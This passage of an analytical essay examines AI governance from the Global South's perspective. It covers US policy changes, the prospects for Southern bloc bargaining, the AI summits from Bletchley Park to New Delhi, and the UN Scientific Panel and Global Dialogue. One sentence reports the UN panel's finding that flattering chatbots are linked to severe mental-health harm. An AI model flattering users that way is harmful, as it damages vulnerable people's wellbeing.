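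The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. A treaty could give its members a common rule and make it harder for them to leave one by one, but it would not bind the United States or stop it from imposing tariffs. Events so far support Anthony and colleagues' warning about acting alone. Their remedy is untested because no Southern alliance has yet imposed a common digital tax and faced the response.

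### What became of the American institutions

Much of the plan also depended on the US government's goodwill. Anthony and colleagues wanted the United States to apply the same standards abroad that it was adopting at home, and pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

Anthony and co-authors proposed that the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that evaluated advanced models, help build the system for reporting harms. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included guarding against what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The institute still has the technical staff to help build the reporting system, but its mandate is now in tension with the proposal.

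Anthony and colleagues assigned the work with local civil society to "international development agencies" and did not name USAID, Anthony's former employer. The Trump administration cancelled most of USAID's programmes in early 2025, and the State Department took over the rest on 1 July. The proposed work has therefore lost its main potential funder, though other rich countries also have development agencies.

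The Federal Trade Commission and NIST still exist, so parts of the plan could return under another US administration. The proposals that Southern governments and communities can carry out themselves have lasted better. Regional bodies can still coordinate, and legislatures can still change copyright law. Consumer authorities could share complaints with each other without an American partner, though they would have less access to the companies' headquarters, and that access was the reason for involving US agencies.

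### Whether the South can bargain as a bloc

With less help available from Washington, more depends on what Southern states can do together. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, think these states are unlikely to form a lasting bloc on AI in the near term. They divide them into four types:

- Most African Union members put development first but lack computing power, capital and staff.
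- ASEAN members use non-binding regional guidelines to keep some room between American, European and Chinese rules.
- India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want more control over their own technology and regulation.
- Pacific and Caribbean states, among others, depend on rules and tools that outsiders supply.

The gaps in capability are very large. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, less than 6 percent of the American total. Some countries rely on American cloud services and others on Chinese infrastructure and open models, so a measure against one supplier would hurt only some of them. Their preferences also differ, and the strongest states may pursue their own interests in the South's name.

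The report covers about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 Southern economies, and Cai and Guan acknowledge that they based their classification partly on estimates. The basic objection does not depend on how they classify each country.

This argument applies only partly to Anthony and colleagues, who also say that the South is not a monolith. They propose choosing opportunities for joint bargaining by need and region, which is close to the loose, single-issue coordination that Cai and Guan expect. The tax talks fit this description, since a regional group has formed there with allies on particular points. The African Group has opposed binding arbitration and resisted giving existing OECD-backed arrangements a privileged place. India sided with the group on keeping the convention's principles in the main text, while Mexico preferred to move them to the preamble.

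Larger gatherings are possible when the subject is less divisive. Around 100 states sent representatives to a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But a government gives up very little by joining a group that asks for training and technology. Cai and Guan observe that most Southern coordination on AI still consists of declarations and working groups, without shared funds or joint purchasing. They recommend that regions buy cloud services and computing power together and insist on contracts that let governments move their data to another supplier. This would also be collective bargaining, and it would need only the countries buying together.

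Lakshmee Sharma, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since developed a more modest approach. In *South-South AI Collaboration*, Sharma and Munga (2026) propose three steps: build on existing projects, create lasting settings where practitioners can work together, and pool finance for shared infrastructure. For the second step, they want temporary working groups, each solving one problem and delivering a practical result. One group might link Indian, Brazilian and southern African computing programmes to write common guidance on buying and sharing capacity.

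Some of what they propose already exists. South Africa's public supercomputing centre serves researchers in neighbouring countries. LatAm-GPT, a language-model project coordinated from Chile, combines data from more than thirty institutions, which generally keep ownership of their data and license it for agreed uses. These licences offer a practical answer to the conflict between openness and community control, although it is not yet clear how well the model will perform.

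Sharma and Munga also draw on Brazil's earlier sharing of savannah farming methods with African countries, which had mixed results. Productivity rose in some regions, but in some places the methods contributed to soil degradation and water stress until farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia adapted them. A tool from another Southern country can therefore also be based on assumptions that don't fit local conditions. India's public programme for AI computing would also be hard for many smaller states to copy, because they lack the large budget, skilled staff and bargaining power it relies on.

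This approach requires less of governments than a common tax would and gives Washington less reason to retaliate, but it also puts less pressure on the companies. Shared computing and data would reduce dependence gradually, but a working group on languages cannot make a foreign developer answer complaints or pay more tax.

### The Oxford alternative

*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Oxford's Martin School, starts from a problem that Anthony and colleagues largely leave aside. Advanced AI has both useful and dangerous applications, so the countries that lead in it have a reason to restrict access. Any plan to share the technology more widely therefore has to address those countries' security and commercial concerns.

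Anthony and co-authors propose combining interest alignment, participatory architecture and safety assurance. The arrangement should benefit both sides, give excluded countries a voice, and provide evidence that wider access will not create unacceptable dangers. They assess options ranging from building models domestically to "structured access", in which people use a deployed model under controls set by its provider. The near-term steps they propose include better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies.

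Both papers recommend stronger regional bodies. To persuade the leading AI powers, Anthony and colleagues appeal mainly to fairness and the value of global trust in AI, while Adan and colleagues offer security in return for access. That offer may be more persuasive to a government unmoved by appeals to fairness and trust. But the leading powers could define safety themselves and use it to justify keeping control. Structured access in particular leaves the provider in charge, so a country could gain the use of a model and still be the dependent consumer that Anthony and colleagues describe.

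Safety assurance would need to cover the deployment risks that Orembo describes as well as dangerous capabilities. If Southern regulators helped design the tests, the same process could check for both. The training in standards that Anthony and colleagues recommend would give those regulators some of the skills they would need.

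## How the AI summits and UN processes compare with the argument

When Anthony and the co-authors published their paper in April 2024, one AI summit had taken place, the UN Advisory Body was about halfway through its work, and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, was still a draft.

Anthony and colleagues were cautiously hopeful about the summits and the UN processes. They called US Vice President Kamala Harris's remarks at the Bletchley Park summit a crucial first step towards consistent American standards at home and abroad. They said the same of the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution, which the United States proposed and more than 100 countries co-sponsored. They described efforts to make the UN Advisory Body more representative as "a positive start". The Global Digital Compact offered Southern governments a place to bargain together, although some critics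 found its recommendations too centred on states. But Anthony and colleagues did not think wider membership alone would be enough.

Anthony does not appear to have commented publicly on the later summits or the UN Scientific Panel, so the rest of this comparison applies the 2024 argument to them and is not Anthony's own assessment.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The AI summits have no permanent secretariat and no open procedure for choosing hosts, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Each host therefore has considerable control over the guest list and the agenda. The table draws on that account, on *France’s AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS, and on *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* by Research ICT Africa.

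| Summit | Main theme | Who took part | Who signed | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most advanced AI | 100 people from 30 countries | 29 governments, including the US and China | Cooperation on safety; a British safety institute |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | A smaller gathering | 10 countries and the EU | A network of safety institutes; voluntary company commitments |
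| Paris, February 2025 | Adoption and investment | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries | 61 countries and blocs, but not the US or UK | A public-interest AI platform; research on jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access | Open to the public; more than 100 countries | More than 90 countries, including the US and China | Voluntary schemes for access, shared tools and skills |

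The Bletchley Park summit led to a regular scientific report on AI safety. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, the 30 nations invited to the summit, including Brazil and Chile, each got a place on the panel that advises the report's chair. Most African and Asian governments had not been invited, so they had no nominee of their own.

The Seoul summit added inclusivity to the agenda, but only 11 parties signed its leaders' declaration. Ministers from a wider group of countries backed a separate statement. The planned network of safety institutes began with the European Union, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It included no country from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Kenya joined later, but the network's original membership helps to explain the narrow focus that Orembo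 criticises.

The Paris summit was much larger. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract investors to France, and he announced commitments of more than €109 billion. The summit's declaration called for wider access to AI to reduce the digital divide. Backers put $400 million into Current AI, an initiative for public-interest AI.

The British government refused to sign, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States also turned down the non-binding text, reportedly objecting to its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Less than a year earlier, Anthony and colleagues had hoped that the US government would help bring Southern concerns into international rules.

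### New Delhi

India was the first country in the Global South to host one of these summits. Bhatt (2026), in *From Safety to Impact*, describes a decisive shift there towards spreading and using AI for development. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that more than 20 heads of state attended, along with the chiefs of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* estimates total attendance at 300,000, while Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, estimate it at 600,000.

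The Indian government set the agenda through seven working groups that it called "chakras". Its aims were partly commercial. According to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, one goal was to project India as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", and wider access to computing power, data and algorithms was listed last. A host from the Global South can have interests that smaller countries there do not share.

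Research ICT Africa counted 88 signatories to the New Delhi Declaration, and by March, Hickok and colleagues put the number above 90. Research ICT Africa says 75 percent were from the Global South and 35 percent from the North. Those shares add up to 110 percent, but a Southern majority is plausible. The United States signed this time.

The declaration supported national sovereignty, open-source systems and wider access to AI. It came with voluntary initiatives, including a charter on affordable access to basic AI resources, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another, and a collection of tools for building trustworthy systems. Investors pledged more than $200 billion, mostly for infrastructure.

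The commitments were much weaker than the themes. Research ICT Africa calls them "operationally thin" because the declaration did not explain how countries without computing power or capital would get either. Hickok and colleagues add that the declaration neglected human rights and that nobody is responsible for checking whether signatories keep their promises. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reports analyst Marília Maciel's view that the cautious wording was a retreat from even modest collective ambition, and that the summit largely ignored the UN's work on AI.

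Campaigners and researchers had more opportunities to speak than at earlier summits. The organisers put civil society sessions on the official programme, and one side event drew more than 400 people. But they excluded civil society groups on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues object that the organisers set the terms of participation and did not connect it to the decisions. They have an interest in the matter because they work for organisations that want a larger role for civil society, and they helped to run the side event. Alanoca and Okolo describe the same exclusion and add that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

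Southern governments did not act together either. Brazil promoted digital sovereignty and multilateral rules as an alternative to the dominance of American companies. Dias (2026) argues in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that these proposals were sidelined. India used the summit to join Pax Silica, an American-led pact on supply chains for chips and AI, according to CircleID's *AI The Squandered Opportunity in India*. Such divisions make joint bargaining difficult.

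*AI in the Global South*, the Inter-American Dialogue's summary of a discussion with Brazilian officials, presents the summit more favourably, as a move towards a stronger voice for emerging economies. The summit also gave researchers a place to organise. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes the launch of a network meant to bring Southern perspectives into AI safety work. If the network gets funding, it could produce some of the evidence on deployed systems that Orembo says is missing.

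The New Delhi summit is the closest thing so far to a test of whether more seats are enough. A Southern government chose the themes and access became central to the discussion, yet the declaration gave poor countries no claim on anyone's money or computing power. This fits Anthony and colleagues' conclusion better than their explanation. They blame rules written by people who misjudge conditions in the Global Majority, but the declaration clearly identified unequal access and still didn't oblige anyone to address it. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African research institute SAIIA, offers a blunter explanation, that only those who own what the system needs get to write the rules.

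### The Advisory Body and the Compact

Every UN member state has a seat at the UN by right. In their final report, published in September 2024, the 39 experts on the UN Advisory Body recommended seven new institutions or arrangements: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for building capacity, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office within the UN. The fund and the capacity network came closest to addressing the practical needs that Anthony and colleagues describe.

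Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month and committed to creating the panel and the dialogue. The General Assembly set up both in 2025. Neither can distribute money or computing power.

A bloc of 134 developing countries bargained collectively in the talks on the panel, as Anthony and colleagues had hoped. The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and some part in guiding the panel's administration. Northern governments strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke represented the bloc in UN negotiations on AI, so this is one side's account. The governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules.

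The bloc's demand complicates the complaint that the Compact was too state-centred, because Southern governments wanted more power for states while the North favoured independence from governments. Anthony and colleagues want a larger role for both Southern governments and Southern communities, but the two could conflict on this question. A government that helped to choose the experts might prefer someone unlikely to scrutinise its own welfare software.

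### The Scientific Panel

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly appointed them later that month, over American objections, for a term that runs until February 2029. They include two people each from Germany and the United States, and others from Nigeria, Uganda, Pakistan and Mexico, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Gawel (2026) reports in *Can we all get on the same page with AI?* that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Devex the panel has roughly equal numbers from the North and South. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

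That is a better balance than at Bletchley Park or Seoul, but factors other than nationality could also influence the panel. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel has not shown how it secures its independence.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published its first findings on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) sets out where scientists agree and disagree and does not recommend policies. The panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and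 colleagues, 2026). The panel attributes the AI divide to unequal capacity to influence how the technology develops, as well as to unequal access. Anthony and colleagues made a very similar point about producers and consumers, and every UN member can now cite the panel for it.

The report also covers the rapid progress of AI agents, the slower development of methods to control them, and links between flattering chatbots and severe mental-health harm. It therefore covers both frontier risks and everyday harms, unlike the first two summits. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) highlights the report's finding that more than 40 types of governance instrument exist and that most governance is voluntary and happens inside companies. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence, so governments still have to decide how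 to respond.

### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. This was a real change for the 118 countries that were in none of the seven initiatives the UN Advisory Body counted. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

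Six months of consultations produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. This shows that a forum's priorities depend on whether it listens mainly to states, which was the worry about the Compact. Tanner and colleagues do not separate Northern from Southern governments, however, so readers cannot tell from this result what the South wanted.

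The main result was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing AI initiatives without creating a global regulator. Smaller groups of countries could share computing power or agree on common standards, and a partnerships hub would help them find each other. Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility between national rules by 2027. Countries would start with shared definitions, comparable risk categories, common incident reports and tests in several languages. Chatham House considers this minimum achievable because the work is technical, but says it cannot bind the United States or China.

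Costa Rica's list, so far only a suggestion, is closer to Anthony and colleagues' proposals than anything in the New Delhi Declaration. Common incident reports would provide part of the shared system for reporting harms that they wanted, and tests in several languages would reveal failures that English-language tests miss.

Officials and experts gave the Geneva meeting mixed reviews at a private discussion in late July, which Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the speakers. More than one saw the meeting as the first real chance for Southern governments to shape global AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and the next steps unclear.

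Rival groupings are also competing for members. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Few of them were African and none were Western. Pax Silica had grown to 24 signatories by then. Some speakers at the July discussion feared that the two groupings would push governments into American and Chinese camps, leaving less room for a Southern position.

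### Objections to the UN's role

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, argued in 2024 that the UN was overreaching on AI. Others doubt that the UN's slow bureaucracy can keep up with the technology. The UN's answer to the charge of overreach is that its AI panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* from UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe.

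This is a good answer for now, but the UN's role could grow. Oweke's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* explains that summaries of the Dialogue's sessions will feed into talks among governments about common priorities, and then into a review of the Compact. The review could lead to negotiations on a binding treaty or end the UN's AI work. Oweke argues for the UN on grounds of legitimacy. Without the UN, in this view, exclusive clubs would keep making the rules, and other countries would come to depend on technology and standards they had no part in creating.

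Other critics think the UN is too accommodating to the companies. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's vision helps keep AI concentrated in a few hands. In July 2026 the ITU, a UN agency, launched a commission of about 44 members that includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google and heads of state from countries such as Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. The commission gives those governments more direct access to the companies' leaders than a regional sales office would, but it also gives the companies a say in how the UN defines the problem.

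A further objection is that experts from poor countries who trained and made their careers in the North may share the assumptions of their Northern colleagues, so a count by nationality could exaggerate how much the panel's outlook has changed. Adji Bousso Dieng, listed for Senegal, and Alvitta Ottley, listed for Saint Kitts and Nevis, have both built careers at American universities. Anthony and colleagues' own reasoning partly supports this objection, because their definition of the Global Majority does not depend on nationality.

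However, many of the strongest researchers from poorer countries have moved abroad. Anthony and colleagues describe this brain drain and note that almost 60 percent of elite AI researchers work in the United States. A rule that accepted only people who had stayed in their home countries would exclude much of the available expertise. Researchers who know both settings may also be better at noticing assumptions that hold in one but not the other. The United Nations says members serve in a personal capacity, so they aren't expected to argue for their governments. The preliminary report's account of the AI divide suggests that Southern concerns did reach the panel, although it doesn't identify who raised them.

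### Plans for 2027

The Global Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the panel's first full report is due the same year. The Dialogue's mandate covers only that one further session, while the panel's members serve until 2029. Tanner and colleagues say that the May session will coincide with the review of the Compact, but Oweke expects the review between October 2027 and August 2028. If Oweke is right, governments will have time to consider the results from New York before they decide whether to continue either body. Chatham House warns that a new Secretary-General might give the Dialogue a lower priority, though they could not abolish it.

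Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host it and host the 2028 summit, though Hickok and colleagues described this as unconfirmed in March 2026. Oweke reports early signs that the Swiss summit will return to safety and security. That would suit Abungu and colleagues and others who want Southern governments to pay more attention to advanced AI. But it could push access and everyday harms off the agenda a year after the New Delhi summit focused mainly on access.

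Getting to Geneva will also be harder for many people from poorer countries, because the city is expensive and some will need visas. Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers to support those who need help, choose dates that people from different regions can manage, and involve civil society in planning the agenda.
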